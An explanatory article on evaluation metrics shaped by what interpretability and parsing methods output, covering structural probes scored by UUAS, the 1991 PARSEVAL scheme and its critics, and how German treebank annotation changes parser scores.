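# Evaluation metrics chosen to fit what an interpretability method can output

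## What a metric is for, and how a method's output can decide it

An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out what a neural network has learned, or how it gets from an input to an output. Its result may be a tree drawn over a sentence, a ranked list of words, a short description in English or a number between 0 and 1. Researchers score that result with a metric, usually by comparing it with a reference answer called the gold standard. The metric has to accept whatever the method produces, and this requirement sometimes determines which metric a study uses. The metric is then method-fitted, meaning that its form comes from what the method can output rather than from the question the study is meant to answer.

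Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for English grammar inside BERT, a language model that had never received grammatical trees as input. The trees they recovered link pairs of words without showing which word governs the other. They scored the trees on these undirected links, and the best layer of the larger BERT got 82.5% of the links right. They argued that capturing most of the grammatical scheme "implies an understanding of English syntactic structure", and concluded from results of this kind that whole syntax trees are present in the model.

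### Trees, matches and probes

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. A constituent tree groups words into units called constituents. *The dog chased a cat* has four, counting the whole sentence, which brackets can show: [[The dog] [chased [a cat]]]. A dependency tree instead links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In the same sentence, *The* depends on *dog*, *dog* on *chased* (as its subject), *cat* on *chased* (as its object) and *a* on *cat*. A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have annotated with either kind of tree. Its trees are the usual gold standard for a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences.

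Suppose a parser returns only two brackets for this sentence, [The dog] and the whole sentence. Both are correct, so its precision, the share of returned items that are correct, is 2/2, or 1. Its recall, the share of correct items that it returned, is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

Dependency trees are simpler to score in one respect. A tree over five words always has four links, so precision and recall are equal and one number is enough. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of gold-standard links that appear in the output, whatever their direction or grammatical label. A program that joins each word to the next, with no analysis, would output The–dog, dog–chased, chased–a and a–cat. Three of these four links are in the gold tree, so UUAS is 75%. The score stays the same whichever word the program makes the head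 of each pair, even though the number of correct directed links changes. If the left-hand word is always the head, all four directed links are wrong, and if the right-hand word is always the head, three are right.

Researchers study a neural network through its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. BERT-large computes 1,024 of them for each word at each layer. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from another model's activations. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, say that a probe should expose what is already there and not "dig" for it, because a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn the task on its own. Even a modest probe shows only whether the model encodes the property in a form that the probe can extract, which the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural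 Probes* calls a "proxy question". It doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their training task never required.

### From question to score

A study that reports a score starts with a question, such as how much English grammar BERT has learned. The researchers narrow the question to a property they can define, such as the dependency structure of a sentence. They then choose a gold standard that records this property, here the trees of a treebank, and a metric that scores the method's output against it. To answer the original question, they reason back from the score through each of these choices.

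Social scientists use a similar chain to measure things like democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it to AI in four levels: a background concept with all its loose meanings, a "systematized" concept with an explicit definition, the instruments, and the measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, found much the same in explainable AI. They read eleven surveys and found metrics that researchers had introduced without stating which property they were meant to capture. The second link of the chain, then, is often missing. If nobody has written the property down, little prevents the format of the method's output from deciding how a broad question is measured.

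It is normal for a method to have some influence on how researchers define what they are measuring. Wallach and colleagues expect researchers to revise their definition in light of feasibility and cost. This becomes a problem when researchers narrow the definition to suit the method but keep asking the original, broader question.

Research on syntax in language models shows how the detail in a metric can follow the detail in a probe's output. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) used Hewitt and Manning's probe for the distance between words, but distances alone cannot identify which of two linked words is the head. To use the standard score that counts direction, the study added a second probe for each word's depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a probe that also outputs the type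 and direction of each link, and its evaluation includes metrics for type and for labelled structure. The original kind of probe, which recovers neither, is still "ordinarily scored" by UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), according to Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. This pattern doesn't prove that the output determined the choice of metric, since the polar study also set out to examine more than undirected structure.

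A method's output can influence the research question as well as the metric. Hu and colleagues describe a tendency to assume that a phenomenon is organised at the level where the method returned promising results. For example, a researcher whose tool returns single neurons will be inclined to conclude that the network stores the concept in single neurons.

Explanations of image classifiers show how the links interact. They are often heat maps of the pixels that mattered, which researchers compare with a region outlined by an expert. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) treat the resulting score as a joint product of the explanation method, the form of the gold standard, the metric, the choice between raw and thresholded values, and the threshold. They also list what each metric measures. The "pointing game" measures whether the most important point lies inside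 the region, and intersection over union measures how far the explanation and the region overlap. If a map puts all its weight on one pixel inside a region of a hundred pixels, their formulas give 1 for the pointing game and 0.01 for the thresholded overlap, so a researcher whose method produces sharp peaks has an obvious reason to prefer the pointing game.

### Seven places where the output gets in

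Evaluators can fit a metric to the methods' output by deleting from the gold standard whatever the methods don't produce or don't agree on. *Corpus Annotation for Parser Evaluation* (Carroll, Minnen and Briscoe) explains that PARSEVAL, the 1991 scheme that scores parsers by matching brackets, leaves out negation, auxiliaries and punctuation, among other things, because grammars bracket them differently.

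A metric also reflects a choice of what to count. UUAS counts links but ignores their direction and label, and it pools every grammatical relation into one percentage. When Vigneaux and colleagues split that percentage by relation, they found accuracy varied widely between relations.

A distance probe outputs a table of distances between words. To turn the table into a tree, researchers run an algorithm that joins all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. The algorithm returns a tree for any such table, even one filled with random numbers, so getting a tree is no evidence of grammar.

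The choice of examples matters too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common way to test a description of a neuron is to gather only the inputs that activate it strongly and ask people whether the description applies. Here those inputs are the dogs and the cat, so "animal" and "pet" both get perfect scores. The test measures only recall. Including the other three pictures would show that "animal" is too broad, with a precision of 0.5.

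A method and a metric may also use the same operation. The deletion metric, which Gipiškis and Kurasova use as a worked example, masks the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. They warn that a method could score well by picking parts whose removal makes the input look unnatural, whether or not those parts explain the original decision. A method that finds important words by deleting them and measuring the same drop in confidence is searching directly for words that score well on the metric.

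Sometimes much of the answer is available without the method. Hewitt and Manning tested a baseline that links each word to the next without consulting a model, and it got a UUAS of 48.9% on their English test set. Their method's score of 82.5% is therefore better judged against that baseline than against zero.

Finally, a method's output can decide whether the metric depends on a threshold. A detector of deceptive answers, for example, outputs a score for each case. A popular metric for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. AUROC suits a method that outputs only scores because it needs no threshold. But anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

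### Validity is not reliability

A metric is reliable if it gives consistent scores when the thing measured has not changed, and valid if those scores are evidence about what the researchers claim to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this distinction for evaluations of AI agents, using terms from psychological testing, where this kind of validity is called construct validity.

UUAS is very reliable, since two people who compute it from the same trees under the same rules will get the same number. But it ignores the direction of each dependency, so it can't show whether a model knows which word governs which. Method-fitted metrics like this have a validity problem, which reducing noise with a larger treebank or more runs won't fix.

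*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) proposes a stability check for automated scores of neuron explanations. The check repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, such as the text corpus, and computes how well the runs agree. Agreement below 0.5 counts as poor, where 1 is perfect. Passing the check is a minimum condition for comparing results and "not a guarantee of validity".

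Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These benchmarks test what models can do, so the figures are only a hint about evaluations of interpretability methods.

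### Declared fit, inferred fit and plain flaws

The accusation that someone chose a metric to suit a method needs evidence beyond the metric's weakness, and that evidence varies in strength.

In the clearest cases, researchers say that they chose a metric to fit their method's output. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) extracts trees from attention, the weights with which a language model relates each word to the others. Some of the model's attention components point from a word to its syntactic head, and others point the other way. The paper gives this as its reason for scoring undirected links. It calls the undirected score "a less strict measure" than the directed one, but notes that it has a long tradition.

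In other cases, a reader can only infer from the match between output and metric that the metric was chosen to fit. *More Room for Language* (2024) also extracts trees from attention. It treats the attention weights as an undirected graph, takes a tree from it, and scores the tree by UUAS. The idea is that a model with better syntactic understanding should make better use of syntactic structure in its attention. UUAS matches the output exactly, but it is also the customary metric for this kind of work and may have been chosen only for that reason.

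It is less clear whether Hewitt and Manning chose their metric to fit their method's output. They give a linguistic reason for probing distance instead of headedness. Grammarians disagree about which word is the head in phrases with prepositions, determiners or auxiliaries, and a distance probe doesn't require the model's representations to match any one choice. That is a reasonable basis for ignoring direction in those phrases, but UUAS ignores it for every dependency.

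A metric can also be bad for reasons unrelated to any method's output format. Karagoz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that intersection over union favours large objects, because their many interior pixels outweigh errors at the boundary.

### When a fitted metric is fine

Wallach and colleagues argue that validity depends on the purpose of the measurement, so the same fitted metric can be sound in one study and misleading in another. If the question is whether undirected links can be recovered from a model, UUAS suits both the question and the method. Hewitt and Manning partly narrow their question in this way, describing the probe in their discussion as a test of one strict hypothesis about distances between words, not of "syntactic knowledge broadly construed".

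The other standard use of a metric is to compare versions of one method. Carroll and colleagues list this among the reasons for evaluating parsers, since developers need to know whether a new version is better than the last. Both versions produce the same kind of output and have the same omissions, so a higher score usually means that something improved, even if the score is weak evidence about grammar in general. The comparison works only if the versions differ in something the metric counts. If a developer changed the earlier word-chaining program so that the head of each link was the right-hand word instead of the left-hand one, the program would go from no correct directed links to three out of four, but its UUAS would stay at 75%.

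## PARSEVAL: scoring only what every grammar had in common

Two versions of one parser are easy to compare because both produce the same kind of tree. In the early 1990s, several companies and universities had parsers for general English, but each used its own grammar, and their trees looked very different. PARSEVAL, which Black, Abney and colleagues (1991) described in *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars*, came out of an attempt to compare these parsers.

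### Six constituents in three sentences

The group began by comparing grammars, leaving parsers aside. Experts from nine organisations, including IBM, AT&T, Boeing and the University of Pennsylvania, each wrote down the parse they would ideally want their own grammar to give. The paper prints three of the sentences, taken from the Brown Corpus of American English texts, and marks the constituents that all nine grammars recognised. In *The famed Yankee Clipper, now retired, has been assisting as a batting coach*, these were *a batting coach* and *as a batting coach*. Not all nine grammars bracketed the sentence's subject. In the second sentence, they shared only *with Gore Court*. In the third, they shared *very serious*, *Criminal court* and a longer phrase that begins with *of*.

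Much of the disagreement was about small things. Some grammars treat a comma as a separate item in the tree, and others attach it to the word beside it. Some put each auxiliary verb (*has*, *been*) at its own level of a nested verb phrase, while others keep the auxiliaries together. Grammarians differ on whether the *to* of an infinitive belongs with the verb alone or with the whole verb phrase. Only some grammars use null categories, which are silent placeholders in the tree.

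No single grammar could serve as the standard for the other eight without some adjustment, so the group deleted the points on which the grammars differed and scored what was left. They also judged a parse only by where its constituents begin and end, not by the names it gives them (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on). Grishman, Macleod and Sterling explain in *Evaluating Parsing Strategies Using Standardized Parse Files* that the labels had to be dropped because those of different systems "may be entirely different". Two of the 1991 authors came from the same New York University project, so this is close to a first-hand account. PARSEVAL's creators therefore openly fitted their metric to parsers' output, though to what the output of many systems had in common rather than to the output of one.

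### From two trees to three numbers

The first step erases six kinds of items from both the parse and the gold standard: auxiliaries, *not*, the *to* of an infinitive, null categories, possessive endings, and punctuation outside words. It erases an auxiliary only when it accompanies another verb, so *has* is erased from *has been laughing* but kept in *has a dollar*. The second step starts at the innermost brackets and works outwards, removing every pair that now encloses nothing, a single word, or a single constituent.

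Black and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence *Miss Xydis was best when she did not need to be too probing*. After *did*, *not*, *to* and the full stop are erased, one grammar's parse reduces to the first line below, and the treebank's parse to the second.

    ((Miss Xydis) (was best) (when she (need (be (too probing)))))
    ((Miss Xydis) (was best (when (she (need (be (too probing)))))))

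Because *not* has been removed, the score cannot reflect where a parser attached it. The two trees still differ because the treebank places the *when* clause inside the verb phrase, while the other grammar places it beside the verb phrase.

The erasures did not remove the disagreement in three constructions, so the group asked anyone submitting a parse to redraw those constructions first. For example, if a grammar puts *for us to leave* inside the phrase *necessary for us to leave*, the submitter has to move it up to the top level of *It is necessary for us to leave*. The other two constructions are nouns followed by several modifiers and sequences of prepositions such as *out of*.

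The last step compares the brackets. Besides recall and precision, PARSEVAL counts crossing brackets. A bracket in the parse crosses one in the gold standard if the two overlap and neither contains the other. The paper's own example is the phrase *The prospect of cutting back spending*:

    Gold standard:  ((The prospect) (of (cutting back spending)))
    Parse:          (The (prospect (of ((cutting back) spending))))

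The gold standard has four constituents: the whole phrase, *The prospect*, *of cutting back spending* and *cutting back spending*. The parse has five.

| Constituent in the parse | In the gold standard? | Crosses a gold bracket? |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect of cutting back spending | yes | no |
| prospect of cutting back spending | no | yes, *The prospect* |
| of cutting back spending | yes | no |
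| cutting back spending | yes | no |
| cutting back | no | no |

Three constituents match. Recall is 3/4, because the parse lacks *The prospect*, and precision is 3/5, because two of the parse's five brackets are not in the gold standard. These two brackets lower precision equally, but only *prospect of cutting back spending* contradicts the gold standard. It causes the one crossing, because it joins *prospect* to the words that follow, which the gold standard keeps separate. *Cutting back* only divides a phrase that the gold standard leaves whole, and a grammar that treats *cut back* as one verb would have good reason to do so.

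The main text of the 1991 paper names two principal measures, crossings and recall, and precision appears only in the appendix. Grishman and colleagues note that most automatic parsers produce considerably more brackets than the treebank, which would lower their precision even when they were right, while recall and crossings would still reflect correctness. Later practice stopped allowing for this. EVALB, the program most researchers use to compute the measures, reports an F1 score that weights precision and recall equally, and *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) still treats that score as the standard for constituent parsing.

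### What the 94% measured

The group tried the scheme on 14 sentences from the Brown Corpus and reported an average recall of 94% and a crossing rate of 0.4%. The scored parses were ideal parses supplied by each expert, not parser output. A program built the gold standard from these same parses by computing a "majority parse" for each sentence. The recall figure therefore means that an expert's parse contained, on average, 94% of the majority parse.

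The design guarantees part of that 94%. If a constituent must appear in at least five of the nine parses to enter the standard, average recall cannot fall below 5/9, or 56%. Recall also ignores any constituents an expert draws beyond the majority's. Still, 94% is far enough above 56% to be reasonable evidence that the experts shared a core of structure once the troublesome items were removed. It is harder to say how much the erasures contributed, because the earlier comparison required all nine grammars to agree and the trial required only a majority. That change alone would have raised the figure.

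Given this result, the group felt comfortable adopting the University of Pennsylvania's parses as the gold standard, "crucially" because people had made them by hand. These parses became the Penn Treebank. Real parsers scored lower. Grishman and colleagues' parser, using its fullest set of heuristics, had a recall of 70.6% and a precision of 67.7% on 317 sentences from news reports about terrorist incidents.

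### Matching brackets, wrong analysis

Because the 1991 scheme ignores labels, a parse can get a perfect score while mislabelling most of the sentence. Sampson and Babarczy (2003), in *A test of the leaf-ancestor metric for parse accuracy*, argue for a rival metric that compares the labels above each word. They give the example of a parser that analysed *yes, for they deal with distress*. It put all the brackets in the right places but labelled the clause *for they deal with distress* as a prepositional phrase, as if *for* were a preposition like *with*. The parse scores 1.0 when labels are ignored, but only 0.333 when each bracket must also have the right label.

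Because PARSEVAL ignored labels, annotators only had to draw brackets, and Carroll and colleagues list this ease of annotation among its strengths. Ignoring labels was also unavoidable as long as each system had its own. Then researchers began to build parsers that learned their grammar from the treebank and therefore used its labels. Labelled versions of the metric followed in the mid-1990s, and by 2003, according to Sampson and Babarczy, researchers often preferred them to the original.

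PARSEVAL is also lenient towards parsers that find very little structure, regardless of the choice of labels. Suppose the gold tree has three brackets, and a parser returns the sentence as a flat list of words with one bracket around the whole. That bracket is correct, so precision is 1/1, and it cannot cross any other bracket. Only the recall of 1/3 reflects the parser's failure to find any structure inside the sentence. On *The prospect of cutting back spending*, a flat list would score better than the parse in the table on precision (1 against 3/5) and crossings (none against one), and worse only on recall (1/4 against 3/4).

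F1 sensibly ranks the parse (0.67) above the flat list (0.40), so the leniency matters mainly in studies that report crossings or precision alone. In *Towards a More Careful Evaluation of Broad Coverage Parsing Systems*, Hogenhout and Matsumoto object to scores based only on the number of sentences without a crossing, because a parser can improve such a score by drawing fewer brackets.

The gold standard can be flat as well. Manning and Carpenter, in *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models*, observed that the Penn Treebank's trees have few brackets, so a parser has few to cross. For instance, the treebank gives compound nouns no internal structure, so a parser never has to decide whether *computer power supply* means a supply of computer power or a power supply for a computer.

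Their main example is a classic ambiguity. In *saw the man with a telescope*, either the man has the telescope or the person looking at him does. The treebank would bracket the two readings like this:

    The man has it:     (saw ((the man) (with (a telescope))))
    The viewer has it:  (saw (the man) (with (a telescope)))

The trees differ only in the bracket around *the man with a telescope*. If the first reading is correct and a parser returns the second, its precision is 4/4, its recall is 4/5 and it has no crossings. The opposite mistake gives a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4, also with no crossings. Manning and Carpenter compare this with another common way of drawing the trees, in which *man with a telescope* forms a unit below *the*. There the first mistake produces one precision error, two recall errors and a crossing.

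This matters because a parser usually needs to know something about the words to resolve such an ambiguity. Manning and Carpenter's parser received only the part of speech of each word, yet it reached 83.0% precision and 80.7% recall on sentences of up to 40 words. Only 41.5% of those sentences had no crossings. They point out that the measures score individual decisions, whereas a correct analysis of a sentence requires many correct decisions in a row. PARSEVAL scores did reflect some of what their parser lacked, however. In the figures they quote, an earlier parser that used words reached 86.3% precision and 85.8% recall, although the two tests were not strictly comparable.

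The crossing count can also err in the other direction, by counting one mistake several times. Carroll and Briscoe, in a survey of evaluation methods, note that a single wrong attachment, even a harmless one, can cause *n* crossings if it is *n* levels down in the tree. Hogenhout and Matsumoto give the example *The dog waited for his master on the bridge*. A parser that wrongly groups *his master on the bridge* is almost certain to group *for his master on the bridge* too, so it gets two crossings for one error.

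They then checked how many crossings were actually errors. They ran two versions of a parser on 600 sentences from a Japanese treebank, and a person judged every bracket that crossed the gold standard. For each version, the judge accepted 23% of these brackets as correct under the parser's own style of bracketing. The share would differ with another treebank, but the result shows that even the crossing count, which is meant to pick out real contradictions, can partly measure a difference in style.

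### When a correct parse scores badly

Differences in style do more damage to precision. The New York University grammar divides a sentence into subject, verb and object, while the Penn Treebank divides it into a subject and a verb phrase that includes the object. Grishman and colleagues took 13 sentences that their system appeared to parse correctly and scored them against the treebank. Recall was 85.38% and precision was 76.55%. They then wrote 26 rules to reshape the trees, for example by inserting a verb phrase or by removing brackets from the words before a noun. On the same sentences, recall rose to 94.62% and precision to 92.48%, although the parser itself had not changed.

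Developers of richer grammars faced the same problem. *Heuristics and Parse Ranking* tested XTAG, a large English grammar, on 1,100 sentences from IBM computer manuals and got a recall of 82.34% but a precision of only 55.37%. XTAG's developers attributed the low precision to the grammar's more detailed bracketing. For *your personal computer*, the gold standard has one flat phrase, whereas XTAG nests *computer* inside *personal computer* and that inside the whole phrase. The developers called the measure inadequate for a grammar like theirs but used it to compare their results with those of other systems. The extra brackets probably don't account for all of the low precision, since about 19% of the sentences also contained a crossing.

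In *Modifying Existing Annotated Corpora for General Comparative Evaluation of Parsing*, Gaizauskas, Hepple and Huyck (1998) used a constructed example to separate the effect of a different grammar from the effect of parsing errors. They invented a plausible grammar that differs from the treebank's and wrote out its correct parse of *The monthly sales have been setting records every month since March*. Scored against the Penn Treebank, this parse gets 70% recall and 64% precision. When they added two real errors, a missing noun phrase and a wrong attachment, the scores fell to 60% and 55%. The difference between the grammars had lowered recall by 30 points, and the two errors lowered it by another 10. A developer who saw only the final 60% could not tell how much of the loss came from each.

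Carroll and colleagues conclude that parsers which return more structure than the treebank must "dumb down" their output to get a meaningful precision score, and that this is hard to do accurately. The treebank's annotators followed informal guidelines, and their trees imply more than 10,000 grammar rules, most of which occur only once. Carroll and colleagues grant that PARSEVAL is objective, in that the standard and the criteria are fixed before the test, but they call its results unreliable. The 13 sentences from New York support both points, since anyone can recompute either pair of scores, but which pair a parser gets depends on how much work its developers put into conversion.

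Critics disagreed about the remedy. Gaizauskas and colleagues proposed a gold standard even flatter than PARSEVAL's, keeping only constituents on which most theories agree. They would drop precision and replace the crossing count with "conformance", the share of gold constituents that no bracket in the output crosses. On the sentence about monthly sales, the treebank's parse and the invented grammar's correct parse both get 100% for recall and conformance, while the parse with the planted errors gets 60% for recall and 80% for conformance. The drawback is that even less of each parse counts, since their key for the sentence has five constituents and the treebank's has ten.

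Ezra Black, first author on the 1991 paper, came to favour stricter evaluation. His *Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Natural-Language Parsers* calls PARSEVAL "an extremely coarse-grained tool" that leaves out most of the information in a parse, and describes the agreement among its creators as fairly superficial. He expected developers to prefer rigorous measurements of their own systems to rough comparisons with other people's. For parsers that learn from a treebank, he suggested stricter criteria such as an exact match with the treebank's parse. Manning and Carpenter likewise thought that the special rules of 1991 had made some sense for comparing different theories of grammar, but doubted that they suited statistical parsers. The rules erase details on which grammars disagree, and there are no such disagreements when the parser and the gold standard share one grammar.

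### Parsers that draw no brackets

Carroll and colleagues point out that PARSEVAL measures the similarity between constituent trees, so it cannot score a parser that links words to their heads, or one that gives each word a grammatical function without building a tree. Their alternative scores such relations between words. PARSEVAL could score XTAG, but only on a bracketed tree derived from the parser's primary output. That output is a record of how the grammar assembled the sentence, and it captures dependencies between words. *A Lexicalized Tree Adjoining Grammar for English*, the project's technical report, argues that scoring this record would be a more direct test.

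PARSEVAL did, however, allow some comparison between parsers, where there had been almost none. Black recalls that before 1991 even the author of a parser had no real idea how accurate it was. A year later, seven parser developers applied the scheme to the same test data. In *Beyond PARSEVAL*, the introduction to a 2002 workshop on replacing the scheme, Carroll, Frank and colleagues credit the Penn Treebank and the PARSEVAL measures with a uniform way of evaluating parsers that led to "impressive improvements" in accuracy. They objected that this combination had remained the standard while researchers moved on to other kinds of grammar and to languages with freer word order. The measures were still in use for constituent parsers in 2024, when *jp-evalb* extended them to parsers that split a text into words or sentences differently from the gold standard, which EVALB cannot handle. It aligns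 the two texts and then applies the PARSEVAL measures unchanged.

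## How the shape of the reference tree changes the score

Researchers who test parsers on the Penn Treebank all score them against the same brackets. For German, researchers could choose between treebanks that bracket sentences very differently, and some took the resulting difference in PARSEVAL scores as evidence about the German language.

Parsers had usually scored lower on German than on English, and German's freer word order seemed a likely reason. In *Is it really that difficult to parse German?*, Kübler, Hinrichs and Maier (2006) trained parsers on two German treebanks, Negra and TüBa-D/Z. The parsers trained on TüBa-D/Z scored comparably to an English parser trained on the Penn Treebank, which suggested that German was no harder to parse than English. Parsers trained on Negra scored much lower, by about 16% in work from this period. Researchers attributed the gap to Negra's annotation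 scheme, which they thought was harder to learn.

Rehbein and van Genabith (2007), in *Treebank Annotation Schemes and Parser Evaluation for German*, suspected the metric instead. PARSEVAL scores measure the proportion of brackets that match, and TüBa-D/Z has far more brackets per sentence than Negra or its larger successor, TIGER.

### Where the extra brackets come from

TIGER and TüBa-D/Z both contain newspaper sentences that average about 17 words. TIGER has 8.29 phrasal nodes per sentence (0.47 per word), while TüBa-D/Z has 20.69 (1.20 per word). Each phrasal node is a labelled constituent and so counts as a bracket.

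TüBa-D/Z puts a noun phrase inside every prepositional phrase, where TIGER leaves the words flat. It also allows nodes with only one child. Above the phrases, it adds a layer of "topological fields", which divide a German clause into stretches before, between and after the parts of its verb. Kübler, Maier and colleagues, in *How to Compare Treebanks*, illustrate the difference with an English sentence. Without the labels, their two trees look like this:

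    TIGER style:     (She saw (the dog) (with the telescope))
    TüBa-D/Z style:  (((She)) ((saw)) ((the dog) (with (the telescope))))

Suppose a parser wrongly attaches *with the telescope* to *the dog*. In either style, only the bracket that should close after *dog* is wrong. Two of three brackets are still correct in the TIGER style, and eight of nine in the TüBa-D/Z style (Kübler and colleagues count seven of eight). The same error lowers the score by 33 points in TIGER and 11 in TüBa-D/Z.

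The 1991 rules would have reduced this difference by deleting the four brackets around single words in the second tree, leaving four correct out of five. EVALB, which Rehbein and van Genabith used, counts those brackets.

### The same errors in both treebanks

To test the metric without a parser, Rehbein and van Genabith chose 1,024 sentences from each treebank, matched for length and for the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They inserted the same number of errors of each type into the correct trees and scored the altered trees against the originals.

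In one test, relabelling 1,427 prepositional phrases as noun phrases lowered F1 to 80.02% for TIGER and 92.73% for TüBa-D/Z. The number of brackets explains both scores. The TIGER test sentences average 6.97 phrasal nodes, or about 7,140 in all, so 1,427 errors affect 20% of them. The TüBa-D/Z sentences average 19.18, or about 19,640 in all, so the same errors affect 7.3%. Across all error types, weighted by how often they occurred, F1 averaged 87.09% for TIGER and 95.30% for TüBa-D/Z.

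### One wrong attachment under three metrics

A companion paper, Rehbein and van Genabith's *Evaluating Evaluation Measures*, compares PARSEVAL with two other metrics. It begins with a sentence from TIGER, *Die Regierung rief zum weltweiten Kampf gegen Terror auf* ("The government called for a global fight against terror"). In the gold standard, *gegen Terror* ("against terror") belongs inside the phrase that begins with *zum* ("for the"). The parser attached it to the clause instead, as if the call, rather than the fight, were against terror.

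The gold tree has five brackets: the root, the clause, *Die Regierung*, *gegen Terror* and *zum weltweiten Kampf gegen Terror*. The parser also produced five, but its *zum* phrase stops at *Kampf*. Four brackets match, so precision and recall are both 80%.

The leaf-ancestor metric, which Sampson and Babarczy advocate, scores words instead of brackets. It lists the labels on the path from each word up to the root, with a mark where the word begins or ends a phrase. It then counts the edits needed to turn the parser's path into the gold path. In the simplest version, each insertion or deletion adds 1 to the total. The word's score is 1 minus the ratio of this total to the combined length of the two paths, and the sentence's score is the average over its words.

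The parser's mistake changes three paths. (PP is a prepositional phrase, S the clause and TOP the root.)

| Word | Gold path | Parser's path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampf | PP S TOP | PP ] S TOP | 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 |
| gegen | [ PP PP S TOP | [ PP S TOP | 1 − 1/9 = 0.889 |
| Terror | PP PP ] S TOP | PP ] S TOP | 1 − 1/9 = 0.889 |

The other six words and the full stop score 1, which gives an average of 0.963.

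The third metric scores dependencies, following a method Dekang Lin proposed in the 1990s. A program finds the head of every phrase in both trees and reduces each tree to a list of words, each with its part of speech and its head. Precision and recall are the shares of matching entries. The example has nine words, so each list has nine entries. Only the entry for *gegen* is wrong, because its head should be *zum* but is *rief* ("called") in the parser's tree. The score is 8/9, or 88.89%.

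Rehbein and van Genabith then take a TüBa-D/Z sentence of similar length and complexity in which the parser made the same kind of mistake. The sentence is about someone's connections "with those in power or with the people of Kosovo". The gold tree has 14 brackets and the parser's tree has 13, of which 12 match.

| Metric | TIGER sentence | TüBa-D/Z sentence |
|---|---|---|
| PARSEVAL precision | 4/5 = 80% | 12/13 = 92.31% |
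| PARSEVAL recall | 4/5 = 80% | 12/14 = 85.71% |
| Leaf-ancestor | 0.963 | 0.935 |
| Dependency precision and recall | 88.89% | 88.89% |

(The paper's prose gives 12/14 as 92.31%, but its table has the correct recall.) Only the dependency metric treats the two mistakes as equally serious, which the paper says matches linguistic intuition. One pair of sentences can't establish this in general, but there is a structural reason to expect it. Each word has one head, so the number of entries depends on sentence length, and annotators can't raise it by drawing a deeper tree.

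### The ranking of the treebanks reverses

The comparison on whole test sets used BitPar, a parser that takes grammar rules and their probabilities from the trees in a treebank, without recording which words appear in them. Rehbein and van Genabith trained it on 21,067 sentences from each treebank and tested it on the two matched sets of 1,024 sentences.

| Metric | Trained on TIGER | Trained on TüBa-D/Z |
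|---|---|---|
| PARSEVAL precision / recall | 81.21 / 81.04 | 87.24 / 83.77 |
| Dependency precision / recall | 85.78 / 85.79 | 78.63 / 78.61 |
| Leaf-ancestor | 0.9388 | 0.9258 |

TüBa-D/Z scores six points higher than TIGER on PARSEVAL precision but seven points lower on dependency precision. Rehbein and van Genabith's other paper reports a slightly lower dependency precision for TüBa-D/Z, 76.64%, which widens TIGER's lead.

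The amount of training data also affects which treebank scores higher. With less than a fifth of the data, TüBa-D/Z was ahead on all three metrics. With more data, TIGER overtook it on dependency and leaf-ancestor scores, but TüBa-D/Z stayed ahead on PARSEVAL. TüBa-D/Z's trees yield 5,021 distinct grammar rules, compared with TIGER's 21,163, which may be why a parser can learn them from fewer examples.

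Supporters of TüBa-D/Z had evidence of their own. In earlier experiments, they had reshaped its trees step by step to look like Negra's, retrained the parser after each step and watched its PARSEVAL score fall. They concluded that the original scheme was easier to learn. Rehbein and van Genabith reversed the order, training the parser on the original trees and reshaping its output and the gold standard afterwards. The parser had learned the same grammar and made the same mistakes, but F1 still fell from 91.17% to 83.16%, just below the 83.59% for TIGER. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the parser received the correct parts of speech.)

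Part of this drop comes from nodes with a single child. Removing them from both treebanks' trees, much as the 1991 rules would have done, narrows TüBa-D/Z's lead from 7.6 points to 3.4. A fall in PARSEVAL score after reshaping the trees is therefore no evidence that a scheme has become harder to learn. The experiment doesn't show which parser was better, since the deleted nodes may have been easy to get right.

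Rehbein and van Genabith therefore rejected the claim that TüBa-D/Z was the better treebank for this kind of parser. They also rejected the 2006 conclusion about German, because it compared a TüBa-D/Z score with a Penn Treebank score as though a point meant the same in both. They considered it undecided whether German is harder to parse than English.

PARSEVAL was the customary metric, and nothing suggests that anyone chose it to make TüBa-D/Z look good. The bias arises because the metric counts the units the parser outputs, and the annotation scheme determines how many of those units a sentence has.

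### How far to trust the rivals

The main evidence for the leaf-ancestor metric is an experiment by Sampson and Babarczy. They compared how leaf-ancestor and labelled-bracket scores ranked an error-prone parser's analyses of 500 English sentences. In *it is not a mess you can make sense of*, the parser attached the final *of* at the wrong level, so two of the three brackets ended one word too early. The parse had a bracket F1 of 0.333, in the worst tenth of the sample, but a leaf-ancestor score of 0.952, in the second-best tenth. Only 19 of the 50 parses with the lowest labelled-bracket scores were also among the 50 with the lowest leaf-ancestor scores.

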